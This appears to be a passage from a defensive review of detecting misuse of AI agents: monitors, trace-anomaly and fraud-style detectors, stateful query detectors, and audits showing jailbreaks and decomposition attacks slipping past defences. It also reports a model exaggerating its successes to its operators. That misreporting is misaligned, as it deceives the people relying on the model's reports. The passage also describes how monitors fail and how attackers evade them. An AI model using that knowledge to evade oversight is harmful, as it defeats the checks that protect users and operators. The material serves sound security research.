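A company that uses a single action-judging monitor against both threats would also have to choose one threshold. In the benchmark, the thresholds that met the 10% limit were 8.2 for decomposition attacks and 1.2 for injections. A threshold of 8.2 would meet the limit on both sets, but the 99.7% recall on injections was measured at 1.2.

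The limit on false positives is loose. In the service with a million interactions and 100 attacks, a 10% false-positive rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. Pramod and colleagues chose this limit because few of the monitors could meet a stricter one. With a 2% limit, only one of the six pairings of the three main Gemma monitors with the two kinds of attack had a usable threshold.

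Unrelated requests between the harmful ones lowered recall by only 1 to 5 percentage points, which supports the earlier finding that a language model reading the whole history can ignore irrelevant messages.

### Why the alarms come early

The best Gemma monitor raised its first alarm in time in only half of the decomposition attacks, and this figure overstates its performance because Pramod and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best timing on the test traces. When they instead set the threshold beforehand on separate harmless traces, the monitor that scores quotations raised its first alarm in time in 38% of attacks, early in 52% and late in 2%, and it missed 8%. For the monitor that judges actions, the share of attacks with a timely first alarm fell from 43% to 21%.

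They examined 21 of the early alarms to find out what set them off. Eighteen came at preparatory steps, such as drafting the deceptive e-mail or searching for a target's login details. Two came at steps that were already harmful but had been labelled too late, so the monitor was right. One was groundless. Counting alarms up to four messages before E as timely raised the best monitor's timely share from 50% to 63%.

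An alarm raised early in an attack is correct, and many operators would be glad to stop an agent while it is still drafting a deceptive e-mail. But preparation looks much the same in honest work. For example, a company's security staff may draft such an e-mail to train their colleagues. The benchmark's harmless traces are ordinary tasks, so they don't show how often a monitor that reacts to preparation would interrupt this kind of work.

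The content-judging monitor times its alarms poorly because it scores the user's messages as well as the agent's. It often raises the alarm at the user's request, one message before the agent commits to it. E is always a message from the agent, so this alarm counts as early. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the monitor's scores on the agent's messages, its share of timely alarms rose from 17% to 41%, close to the action-judging monitor's 43%. For decomposition attacks, then, whether a monitor judges content or actions makes little difference to timing.

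The refused attacks test whether a monitor detects that the agent has stopped. Each copies a harmful trace up to some point, where the agent then refuses to continue. When the agent refused at E, before it had done anything harmful, the action-judging monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the traces with most models. The content-judging monitor flagged 82% to 99% with nearly all models. It usually scored the refusal itself 8 or 9 out of 10, apparently because a message explaining why a task looks like fraud confirms that the task is malicious.

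The action-judging monitors almost never flagged the refusal. Their alarms came earlier, at the same preparatory steps as in the complete attacks, so this result and the poor timing largely reflect the same tendency to flag preparation. Whether such an alarm is a mistake depends on its purpose. It prevents no harm, since the agent was about to refuse, but an operator looking for malicious users might want to know about the attempt.

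### What the synthetic traces can support

One model generated all the agents' behaviour and was given the attacker's goal. The agents sometimes acted on that goal before the user had asked for the decisive step. This could have given monitors an artificial clue, so Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 attacks without giving the model the goal. The content-judging monitor's AUC over the first eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. The check covers one possible clue and one monitor, and real tool results may differ from invented ones in other ways.

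The timing results also depend on where a language model, Claude Opus 5, placed E. The model found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 decomposition attacks, and the timing figures exclude those 105. A model from another developer relabelled 40 of the traces and chose the same message in 27. The median window is 10 messages, so moving E by a few messages can turn an early alarm into a timely one, and small timing differences between monitors therefore mean little.

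In the main tests, no attacker adapted to the monitors. In a small additional experiment, Gemma took traces that the action-judging monitor had caught and rewrote the text around the harmful actions, but not the actions themselves. With up to five attempts per trace, it evaded the monitor in none of 40 injections and one of 40 decomposition attacks. A real attacker could also look for less suspicious actions that reach the same goal, which the experiment doesn't test.

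Monitors of this kind are also slow and use a lot of compute, because they reread the history at every step. Longer reasoning does not reliably help. With Qwen3.6 as the monitor, asking for step-by-step reasoning before the score made the output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly lowered the AUC. The compute these monitors need is one reason to look for signals in the course of the agent's work that take less compute to check.

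### Learning the normal course of work

A detector that has learned what normal work looks like doesn't need a definition of harm. In *SKYNET*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained such a detector for systems in which several agents divide up a task. It learns only from harmless runs, so in principle it can flag attacks that nobody has seen before.

Skynet turns each run into a graph whose nodes are steps, such as a plan, a tool call or a message between agents. The edges record which step came first, who delegated work to whom, and where each step got its data. In the office attack, one edge would lead from a stranger's e-mail to the step that sends the invoices.

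Two neural networks then turn the graph into embeddings. The semantic network uses the type of step each node represents, the agent that took it, the tool used and the result. The structural network uses only the shape of the graph, such as how many connections a step has and how far it is from the beginning and the end. "Semantic" has a narrower meaning here than in a guard model, because the network mainly learns what kind of work was done rather than the content of the messages.

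For training, Zhang and colleagues make two kinds of altered copies of every harmless run. In the first kind, they change only details that don't matter, such as the wording of a note or the order of two independent steps. In the second, they break one rule of normal work while changing as little as possible.

| Rule of normal work | How a copy breaks it |
|---|---|
| Agents keep to their roles | An agent takes an action that belongs to another role |
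| Information comes from expected sources | One step takes its input from an unusual source |
| Hand-offs between agents are complete | One hand-off is missing or superfluous |
| The work stays within bounds | A loop or series of retries runs on too long |

For each run, training minimises

−log( exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) )

where s⁺ is the similarity between the embeddings of the run and its harmless copy. The values s⁻ are its similarities to the rule-breaking copies and to other runs, and τ controls how strongly the closest of these count. The loss falls as the harmless copy moves closer and the others move away.

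Normal work comes in many forms, so Skynet groups the embeddings of the harmless runs into 150 clusters. A new run z gets the score

S(z) = min over k of ‖z − cₖ‖²

which is the squared distance to the nearest cluster centre cₖ. Suppose there are two centres, at (0, 0) and (10, 0). A run at (0, 1) scores 1, and a run at (5, 0), which resembles neither kind of work, scores 25. If the detector used only the average of the two centres, (5, 0), the strange run would score 0 and the normal one 26. In Zhang and colleagues' test, replacing the 150 centres with one lowered recall from 95% to 66% at the same false-positive rate.

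The threshold is set so that about 99% of the harmless training runs score below it. In the main test, Skynet flagged five of 562 new harmless runs (0.89%). It found all 111 abnormal runs in a collection of safety tests and all 200 in a collection of agent failures without an attacker. In ATBench, a broader collection of 497 runs, it found 83%, with a recall of 95% for injections in the user's own prompt but only 74% for those in outside material. Zhang and colleagues explain that injections in outside material most resemble normal work, and they recommend also checking the content. The office attack belongs to this group, since reading a message, finding a document and sending it on is a very common sequence.

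These results have a serious weakness because a detector could score well by recognising which dataset a run came from. All the harmless runs come from one dataset, in which agents do household tasks, science experiments and shopping in simulated environments, while the abnormal runs come from three others. The perfect recall on all 17 types of agent failure, from poor planning to faulty memory, makes it more plausible that Skynet does this. Testing it on harmless runs from the same sources as the attacks would show whether it does, but the evaluation includes no such runs.

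Even if the false-positive rate of 0.89% is accurate, Skynet would raise about 8,900 false alarms in a million runs, while catching 74 of 100 injections from outside material. The operator also can't tell from an alarm whether an attacker or an ordinary mistake caused the deviation. However, Skynet takes only 0.08 seconds on average to score a finished run. During a run, the average delay per step was 5 milliseconds at the first step and about 0.1 seconds at the twentieth, where the slowest 5% of checks took more than half a second.

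Results for other detectors of abnormal traces depend heavily on the test. TraceAegis, which compares runs with learned templates, had a reported F1 score above 0.94, but in Zhang and colleagues' comparison it found only 35% of the abnormal runs in ATBench. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario. The paper also cites a detector that was trained on 35,000 synthetic traces and flagged two thirds of harmless data.

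*TrajAD* (2026) found that general language models struggle to tell abnormal traces from normal ones. Gemma's good results as a monitor came from a different kind of test, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. TrajAD's anomalies include endless loops and redundant steps, which can be wrong without looking malicious.

### Signals borrowed from fraud detection

Banks rarely decide that a payment is fraudulent from the payment alone. They also consider whether the recipient is new and whether several large transfers came in quick succession. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, apply this approach to agents. Their detector computes 42 features before each sensitive action:

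- 11 describe the current prompt, such as its length and suspicious keywords;
- 8 summarise the session, including retries and denied actions;
- 6 describe the proposed tool call and whether it fits the user's request;
- 6 describe the context, such as the presence of outside content or sensitive files;
- 11 describe how the interaction has developed.

The last group includes the accumulated risk of the tools used so far, the share of high-risk calls in the last three turns, and whether the recipient or file path is new. It also includes the number of turns between when the agent first reads a sensitive file and when it later sends a message to an outside address.

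A set of 180 small decision trees combines the features into a risk score. Two thresholds divide the scores into three ranges. The system allows actions in the lowest range and blocks those in the highest. In the middle range, it can disable powerful tools or ask the user to confirm.

Yu and colleagues name four patterns of attack.

| Pattern | Turns | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Split exfiltration | 2 | Reads a sensitive file, then e-mails it to an outsider |
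| Context laundering | 4 | Fetches harmless material first, then reads a sensitive file and sends it |
| Privilege drift | 4 | Moves step by step from low-risk to high-risk tools |
| Staged burst | 3 | Reads several sensitive files in a row, then sends them together |

They generated 12,000 artificial interactions from templates and kept 2,400 for testing, half of them attacks. The detector scored each interaction after every turn. The table compares the detector with two text classifiers built on the language model Qwen3-4B.

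| Detector | AUC | Precision | Recall | Attacks stopped before harm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt only | 0.85 | 1.00 | 15% | 15% | 43 ms |
| Last three turns | 0.94 | 0.99 | 55% | 77% | 43 ms |
| 42 features | 0.97 | 0.90 | 66% | 92% | 4.6 ms |

Recall is lower than the share of attacks stopped because every turn of an attack counts as a case to detect, including a harmless first turn, while one alarm before the harmful action is enough to stop the attack. This way of counting gives credit for alarms that would be early under the harm window.

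The feature-based detector has greater recall, but the precision figures imply that it also raised on the order of ten times as many false alarms as the classifier that reads the last three turns. The AUC doesn't reveal this difference. A stricter threshold would reduce the detector's recall advantage, though the published figures don't show by how much.

The speed is more convincing. The detector needs one processor thread, while the text classifiers ran on a graphics processor. For comparison, *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports 32 milliseconds for a small neural network that processes an agent's sequence of steps, and cites 556 to 734 milliseconds for language-model judges.

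The features that describe how the interaction develops contributed most to detection. A classifier using only these features stopped 87% of attacks, and removing them from the full set reduced the share stopped from 94% to 76%. But Yu and colleagues designed several of these features to capture the same patterns they used to generate the attacks. For example, the count of turns between reading and sending directly measures split exfiltration. The experiment therefore shows that a fast classifier can recognise known patterns, though it offers little evidence about attacks that follow other patterns.

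### Honest but unusual work

Suppose the employee asks the office agent to send last quarter's invoices to the company's new auditor. The agent opens sensitive files and sends them to an outside address it has never used. The new address and the short gap between reading and sending both raise the risk score, as they would in an attack. A programmer's agent that reads the documentation, edits a file and then runs a command shows the same steady rise in risk as privilege drift.

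Skynet has a similar problem. Its many clusters keep unusual work from being flagged only if the training data included similar runs. The company's first audit, or its first week with a new tool, may lie far from every cluster centre. Because the threshold was set on past work, the false-positive rate can rise whenever the work changes and stay high until the operator retrains the detector. The effect can be large. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged harmless lookalikes of attacks about three times as often as ordinary sessions.

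The employee's request distinguishes the auditor's invoices from the stolen ones. Yu and colleagues include a feature that records whether the chosen tool fits the user's request. Sending an e-mail fits a request to send invoices but not a request for a summary. In their experiment, however, removing all the tool features hardly changed the share of attacks stopped, so their results are not evidence that this comparison helps. A more practical remedy is for the agent to ask the employee before sending the invoices when the risk score is in the middle range. A false alarm then requires one confirmation, and an employee who wanted only a summary has a chance to stop the attack.

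## What shows only across many requests or accounts?

Some attacks leave evidence only in records that span more than one conversation or agent run. An attacker who can't see inside an image classifier doesn't know which pixels to change, so he sends the same picture many times with small differences and learns from each answer. Each picture may look ordinary, but the series stands out because few honest customers send thousands of almost identical pictures.

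### Distance to earlier requests

A stateful detector remembers earlier requests and compares new ones with them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built one for a service whose customers need an account. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network, the encoder, turns each incoming picture into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 nearest encodings among the customer's earlier requests.
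3. It averages the 50 distances.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it raises an alarm. The service closes the account, and the detector deletes the stored encodings.

Comparing the pixels directly would be simpler, but shifting a picture slightly changes almost every pixel. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to ignore such changes, by minimising

‖a − a′‖² + max(0, m² − ‖b − c‖²)

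Here a and a′ are the encodings of a picture and an altered copy of it, and b and c are those of two different pictures. The first term pulls the copy towards the original. The second pushes different pictures apart until their distance reaches m. If m² is 10, a pair of different pictures adds a penalty of 6 at a squared distance of 4 and none at 12.

Two standard attack programs always succeeded eventually, but only after many requests and alarms. One needed 14,720 requests on average and set off 288 alarms, and the other needed 325,200 requests and set off 6,377. Both set off an alarm about every 51 requests, the highest rate possible, since the detector needs 50 stored requests before it can judge the next one. The attacker loses an account with each alarm. The most effective attack that Chen and colleagues designed against their own detector succeeded on 76% of pictures and used up 97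 accounts for each success. It would have used up only 12 if the detector had used pixel distances instead of the encoder.

This kind of detection makes an attack require a lot of resources but doesn't prevent it. It also can't detect an attacker who prepares the altered picture on their own model and sends only the result.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training pictures would raise an alarm if someone sent them all as requests. At that rate, a customer who sent 1,000 unrelated pictures would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm and losing the account. The real risk is probably lower, because most accounts hold far fewer stored pictures than the training set, so each new picture has fewer close neighbours. But the risk could be much higher for a customer whose pictures naturally resemble one another.

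### Fingerprints across all users

Attackers often control many accounts. A detector that discards all its records when it closes an account can flag at most one attack request in 51, and the attacker keeps the answers to the other 50. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on small colour pictures. Chen and colleagues' detector flagged 1.0% to 1.8% of attack requests, and attackers who continued with new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

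Blacklight compares each picture with recent requests from all users. To do this quickly, it reduces the picture to a fingerprint. For a small colour picture, which consists of 3,072 numbers, the procedure is:

1. Round every number to a coarse scale with steps of 50, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Write the numbers in a row and slide a window of 20 along it, which gives 3,053 overlapping segments.
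3. Combine each segment with a secret random value and compute its hash, a code that is always the same for the same segment and that nobody can practically turn back into the segment.
4. Sort the hashes by size and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Raise an alarm if more than 25 of them also occur in any one stored fingerprint.

If one number changes enough to round differently, at most 20 of the 3,053 segments change. On average, this replaces about 0.3 of the 50 hashes, so the altered copy still matches the original almost completely. The detector can find identical hashes by looking them up in a table, which takes nearly the same time however many fingerprints are stored. Each fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, so a million requests need less than 2 gigabytes.

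Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four classification tasks. It detected every attack before it succeeded, usually within 2 to 7 requests and within 48 on average for the attack that took longest to detect, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Blacklight refuses flagged requests but leaves the account open, partly because false alarms would harm honest users more if they led to bans. No attack succeeded within 100,000 requests when flagged requests were refused.

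### Groups of related requests

Attackers can vary their requests or spread them over time and accounts. Blacklight looks for the single closest match, so a request passes if it is different enough from every earlier one. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead examines whole groups of related requests.

Their detector draws a graph in which each request is a point. It links a new request to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is so low that it could easily be chance. The link's weight is the share of hashes the two requests have in common. A group's score is the sum of its weights, so evidence too weak to raise an alarm by itself adds up, as with CUSUM. Suppose an attacker sends 40 requests, and each after the first shares 30% of its hashes with its closest predecessor. The 39 links give the group a score of 11.7. Two legitimate requests with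 copies of the same picture that share 90% of their hashes score only 0.9. A rule that requires half of the hashes to match would flag the legitimate pair and miss all 40 attack requests.

The detector then runs a statistical test to find groups whose scores are far above the others. A small neural network discards the groups whose shape looks harmless. Attack programs typically send a cluster of variants of one picture, move a step away from it and send another cluster, while links between harmless requests form no regular pattern. Without this network, the false-positive rate in one experiment rose to 5.3%.

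The table compares the method with Blacklight and with PIHA, a similar detector that uses a different fingerprint. The first three rows show averages over several datasets and six attack programs. The adaptive attack in the fourth row adjusts its requests in response to the detector's decisions.

| | Blacklight | PIHA | Query provenance analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack requests caught | 71% | 77% | 96% |
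| Harmless requests flagged | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Requests before the first alarm | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Adaptive attacks that succeeded | 78% | 88% | 4% |
| Harmless video frames flagged | 31.7% | 23.7% | 0.2% |

The graph method is slower to raise its first alarm because it judges requests in groups. Two of the adaptive attacks still succeeded on 18% and 20% of small pictures, since they sometimes needed fewer than ten requests. The method also had an advantage in this test because its neural network was trained on examples from the same six attack programs, so the results are weaker evidence of how well it detects new kinds of attack.

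Blacklight's false-positive rate averaged 0.77%, but most of that came from a single combination of dataset and attack, where the rate was 13%. On large pictures, Blacklight caught 95% of the requests from one attack program in its developers' test but only 3% in this test. The developers used a version of the program that aims for a particular wrong label, while this test used one that accepts any wrong label.

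### Harmless requests that look alike

The last row of the table covers frames from ordinary videos of faces. Consecutive frames show the same person against the same background, so they resemble one another as closely as an attacker's variants do. Adjusting a stateful detector's threshold can't solve this problem alone, because a threshold that doesn't flag these frames also misses more attacks.

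Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived a limit on what such a detector can catch. In words, it is

detection rate ≤ the probability that the attacker's change is no larger than r × M / (1 − false-positive rate)

M is the average distance between two harmless requests. The factor r (at least 1) describes how unevenly the detector's encoding stretches distances. If harmless requests lie close together, a low false-positive rate requires a strict threshold, so M sets an upper limit on the distance at which the detector can raise an alarm. An attacker whose changes exceed this distance escapes detection. The limit on detection therefore falls when harmless requests are more alike and when the attacker makes larger changes.

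The formula is little help in predicting error rates in practice. Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% changes the last factor only from 1.010 to 1.001. For pictures with thousands of pixels, the limit stays close to 100% until the attacker's changes are about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures. In more informative experiments, Hooda and colleagues ran Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million pictures from each of two datasets. Catching more attack requests always meant flagging more harmless ones, and this trade-off worsened as the attacker's changes grew.

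A better encoding can improve this trade-off, and so can evidence other than similarity. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use the classifier's label scores. Their detector first groups similar requests, using a lenient threshold that also lets in many harmless ones. For each group, it then tracks the probability of the label that the classifier chose for the first picture. This probability tends to drift during an attack, because the attacker chooses each request based on earlier answers. Across similar harmless pictures, it should go up and down without a pattern.

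The autocorrelation expresses the difference as a number:

r₁ = Σ (sₜ − s̄)(sₜ₊₁ − s̄) / Σ (sₜ − s̄)²

where sₜ is the score of request t and s̄ is the average score. The scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 have an autocorrelation of 0.4. The same five scores in the order 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 have an autocorrelation of 0. Five scores are too few to rule out chance, so the detector waits for at least 15 similar requests. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which combines the correlations between scores that are one step apart, two steps apart and so on.

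Lee and colleagues mixed attack requests with 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 stills from fixed cameras. With large pictures, they report these averages over five attacks:

| | Attack requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, settings tuned for this test | 54% | 0% |
| Similarity and output scores | 100% | 6% |

Camera stills made up 29% of the harmless pictures, much more than most services would receive, so these false-positive rates don't predict the rates in ordinary traffic. The new method's rate was 9% for one of the attacks. Blacklight's rate of 42% exceeds the share of stills, so Blacklight must have flagged many ordinary pictures too.

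In this test the stills came in random order, which removes any natural drift in their scores. A second test used successive stills and is better evidence. The new method flagged none of the 100 sequences, while Blacklight flagged 96. But a camera filming a street at dusk could still produce a steady change in the scores without any attack. The detector needed only about 25 megabytes of memory and roughly 5 milliseconds per large picture.

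### From pictures to language models

All of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Chen and colleagues note that other kinds of input would need their own encoder, which for text could be an embedding model. Suppose the supplier's e-mail about the invoices went to a thousand companies whose agents run on the same provider's model. The provider could find a thousand close copies, even though each company would receive only one unremarkable message. But newsletters, invoice templates and the fixed prompts that applications attach to every request would form equally tight groups, much like the frames from a camera.

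Similarity between requests helps less against a decomposition attack, which splits a harmful goal into pieces that may not resemble one another. A provider has to connect the pieces through the accounts that send them and the pace and purpose of the work.

Anthropic described such a case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, the company detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It succeeded in a few cases.

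The operators told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the work into technical tasks that looked routine individually. A security tester with a client's permission would send many of the same requests, so a classifier that checked one message at a time had little evidence of misuse.

The activity as a whole was more revealing. Anthropic reports thousands of requests, often several per second, and estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with only occasional human decisions. The sustained activity eventually led to detection, but only after the group had launched its campaign. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the full extent of the operation, banning further accounts as it identified them and notifying the affected organisations. The investigation also found that the model had exaggerated its successes to the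 operators, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work.

The case is a good reason to look at whole accounts, but it can't show how well account-level monitoring works, because campaigns that nobody noticed are missing from the record and Anthropic gives no false-positive rate. A high request rate is also weak evidence of misuse by itself, since any company running many programming agents may send several requests per second.

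### The cost of remembering

Storage is the smallest cost. Chen and colleagues considered a customer who continuously sends 1,800 pictures a minute. Keeping 100 hours of this customer's encodings would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost about 14 cents a month at 2019 prices.

It is harder to decide how long to keep the records. Blacklight's developers suggest deleting all fingerprints every day or two, which limits both the storage and the harm from a leak. But a detector that keeps records for only a day can't connect the parts of a campaign that lasts for weeks. Keeping records longer also slows the attacker. Chen and colleagues estimate that if records are kept for 100 hours, an attacker who used only one account and never set off an alarm would need more than a year to produce one altered picture.

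Privacy is one reason the detector stores encodings of pictures and not the pictures themselves. An encoding still preserves much of what a picture shows, because the detector depends on that information. An embedding of a conversation likewise preserves much of its content, which may concern someone's health or a legal dispute. Blacklight's hashes reveal less, but they match only identical segments. A text detector that used such hashes would find copies of a planted e-mail but miss a reworded version. Hashes also give an investigator nothing to read after an alarm. To learn whether a group of accounts belongs to spies or to security testers, someone has to read what they wrote, so a provider that wants to investigate must keep some of the original text.

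Linking accounts introduces further errors, because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of accounts. A service with 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs of accounts. If a rule wrongly links only one harmless pair in a million, it creates about 5,000 false links. Links can also form chains, so if the rule links A with B and B with C, it may treat all three as one customer even though A and C have nothing in common. Colleagues who share a network connection or a company credit card could easily end up in such a group.

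Weak links can make query provenance analysis much less reliable. When Li and colleagues removed the minimum similarity required for a link in their experiments, precision fell from 98% to 29% on three datasets, and the detector stopped working on the fourth.

Closing every account in a linked group punishes all its members for the behaviour of one. A provider can instead use links to decide which accounts a person should review, and close an account only when its own activity supports the suspicion.

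## Why does a detector that does well in one test fail in another?

A detector's published error rates come from one set of attacks and one set of harmless cases, at one threshold. They can change greatly when any of these changes. For example, Chen, Joshi and colleagues reported a defence success rate of 93% for their monitor of decomposition attacks. When other researchers built a monitor with the same general design, it flagged only 12% of successful attacks.

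### Predicting how a defence will fail

The 12% comes from *Breaking the Assumptions*, in which Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy audited six published defences. They used fluent jailbreaks, and for each defence they worked in four steps:

1. They wrote down the assumption on which the defence depends. If it came with a mathematical guarantee, they took the assumption from there, and otherwise they inferred it from the design.
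2. They asked whether a fluent attack could satisfy this assumption.
3. They predicted what the results would look like if it could not.
4. They ran the defence and compared the results with the prediction, which they had fixed before looking at the data.

They tested the defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They tested five of the defences on single prompts, mostly from public sources such as online forums. Without a defence, an average of 13.3% of these attacks succeeded. They tested the monitor in the last row on conversations of four turns.

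| Defence | What it does | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers | A few changed characters break the attack | 15.2% of attacks succeed |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes the end of the prompt and checks the rest | The attack is a block of text at the end | 13.2% succeed, however much it deletes |
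| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill the gaps | Filling the gaps restores the meaning but not the attack | 10.7% succeed |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the prompt seven times with the same meaning and votes on the answers | Rewriting breaks the attack | 16.0% succeed |
| Perplexity filter | Flags text that surprises a language model | Attacks are unusually surprising | No alarm in 3,000 records |
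| CUSUM monitor | Adds up evidence over the turns | Harmful turns raise the score on average | Flags 12.1% of successful attacks |

Pratap and colleagues predicted that the perplexity filter would raise almost no alarms at any threshold, and it raised none. The 3,000 records provide less evidence than 3,000 different prompts would, because they come from 100 prompts, each tested with six models and five thresholds. If a prompt's perplexity is below the lowest threshold, it is also below the other four. If the protected model doesn't affect a prompt's perplexity either, the result amounts to no alarms on 100 prompts. That is still enough to conclude that the filter would probably catch fewer than 3% of attacks like these.

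Semantic Smoothing failed because it rewrites a prompt while preserving its meaning, and in a fluent jailbreak the meaning is the attack. This is only indirect evidence about semantic detectors, because the method changes the prompt without judging the request. The attack succeeded more often with the defence (192 of 1,200 conversations, or 16%) than without it (80 of 600, or 13%), but a difference this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time, so the results don't show that rewriting made the models less safe.

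Other results in the audit suggest that success rates vary by several points from run to run. The success rate of attacks on the model Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter in place, even though a filter can only block prompts and can't make an attack work. The largest increase, from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, may also be due to chance. A difference of this size would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the audit compares 30 pairs of model and defence, so about one pair should show such a difference even if no defence had any effect.

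The prediction for Self-Denoised Smoothing was hard to refute. Pratap and colleagues expected the model to rebuild the attack and the vote to add noise. Attack success fell from 56% to 28% on one model and rose from 24% to 36% on another, and they took both changes as confirmation. The prediction for Erase-and-Check was more specific. It was that the success rate would stay the same at every depth of deletion, and it did.

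### What the 12% measures

The monitor checked 6,000 conversations, of which 2,526 ended with the model giving harmful help. It flagged 306 of these, or 12.1%. It also flagged 523 of the other 3,474 conversations, or 15.1%, which Pratap and colleagues report as its false-positive rate.

This second figure is probably not a false-positive rate in the usual sense, because the paper describes the whole set as decomposition attacks and calls a conversation "clean" if the model did not comply. The 523 alarms therefore appear to be for failed attacks, and many may have been correct. If so, the monitor caught 829 of 6,000 attacks, or 13.8%, and its false-positive rate for harmless users is unknown. Without that rate, we can't tell whether the monitor was unable to distinguish attacks from harmless use or its threshold was too strict.

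Whether an attack counted as successful also depended on another detector, Llama Guard 3, which labelled each answer as harmful or not. Three people checked a subset of its labels. If it missed a harmful answer, a correct alarm in that conversation was counted as false. Karne found that Llama Guard 3 missed most indirectly worded requests, but it may do better with answers, which usually state the harmful content more openly.

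The audit and the original study differ in almost every part of the test.

| | Chen, Joshi and colleagues | Pratap and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the monitor decides | A language model judges all the requests so far together | The CUSUM rule adds up a score for each turn |
| What produces the score | A language model with a carefully written prompt | A keyword search in half of the conversations, a language model in the other half |
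| Attacks | The researchers' own benchmark of split-up tasks | Four-turn conversations based on public role-play and persona prompts |
| What the figure counts | Attacks with an alarm at or before the decisive request | Successful attacks with an alarm at any time |

Pratap and colleagues chose the decision rule themselves, because the original design doesn't specify how to accumulate evidence over the turns. The rule suits these attacks badly. To average at least 100 harmless messages between false alarms, CUSUM needs a threshold of about 4.6. To reach that within four turns, each message must contribute 1.15 on average, which means it must be about three times as common in attacks as in harmless conversations. An attacker who words every message innocently will usually stay below that level. A model that reads the four messages together may still recognise the attack.

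The keyword search probably lowered the result too, since these attacks avoid obvious words. The published figures combine both halves, but they give a rough upper limit on the language model's detection rate. If both halves had the same number of successful attacks and the keyword search caught none, the language model caught 306 of 1,263, or 24%. So the keyword search can explain only part of the gap.

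Pratap and colleagues suggest that the requests in the original benchmark were individually more suspicious. Another replication supports the original figure for decomposition attacks. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi reran Chen, Joshi and colleagues' prompts with a different language model on tasks from the same dataset. The simplest prompt caught 94% of the decomposition attacks at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. On prompt injections, its AUC was only 0.51, about the same as the benchmark's own content-judging monitor. The 93% and 12% figures can both be correct because they come from different monitors tested on different attacks.

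The protected models' own resistance to attack did not carry over from single prompts to conversations either. Without any defence, four of the six models in the audit refused all 100 single prompts. In the four-turn conversations, attacks on those four models succeeded between 5% and 76% of the time, even with the monitor running.

### Recognising the source instead of the attack

Trained detectors may also fail on new data because they have learned to recognize where their examples came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this with linear probes and 105,000 texts from 18 datasets. The usual test splits each dataset between training and testing, so the probe has already seen similar texts from every source. In a stricter test, Fomin trained the probe on 17 datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset.

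On Llama-3.1-8B, the detector's AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the stricter one, so the chance that a harmless text scores higher than an attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four fully tested models, AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

The drop probably occurs because most of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts. Enron e-mails, for example, are all harmless, so a probe can classify them correctly by recognising their format, without detecting attacks. A separate classifier could identify the dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. Part of the drop may come from the method, because the stricter test pools scores from differently trained probes, and these scores may not be comparable. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 points. Standard techniques for making classifiers ignore such shortcuts did not eliminate the drop.

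Fomin works for a security company and presented the results at a workshop. These results are consistent with the doubts about Skynet, whose harmless and abnormal runs came from different datasets.

### A threshold that no longer fits

A detector can fail if its threshold comes from old data, even if it still ranks new attacks above harmless texts. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released prompt-injection detectors, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta. It set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard dataset, then kept that threshold while changing the attacks. The share of attacks a detector missed ranged from 1% to 97%. All three did badly on instructions, hidden in documents, to change the form of the model's output, for example by answering in another language.

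The choice of threshold was also fragile. The dataset has 399 harmless prompts, so a threshold that flags 1% of them depends on the four that happen to score highest. Many operators would still set a threshold this way, using whatever public data they have.

Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack:

S = average of (1 − p) over all missed attacks

where p is the probability of an attack that the detector assigned. S was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and kind of attack, so the detectors gave the missed attacks an average probability of 1% or less. An operator who sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not find these attacks.

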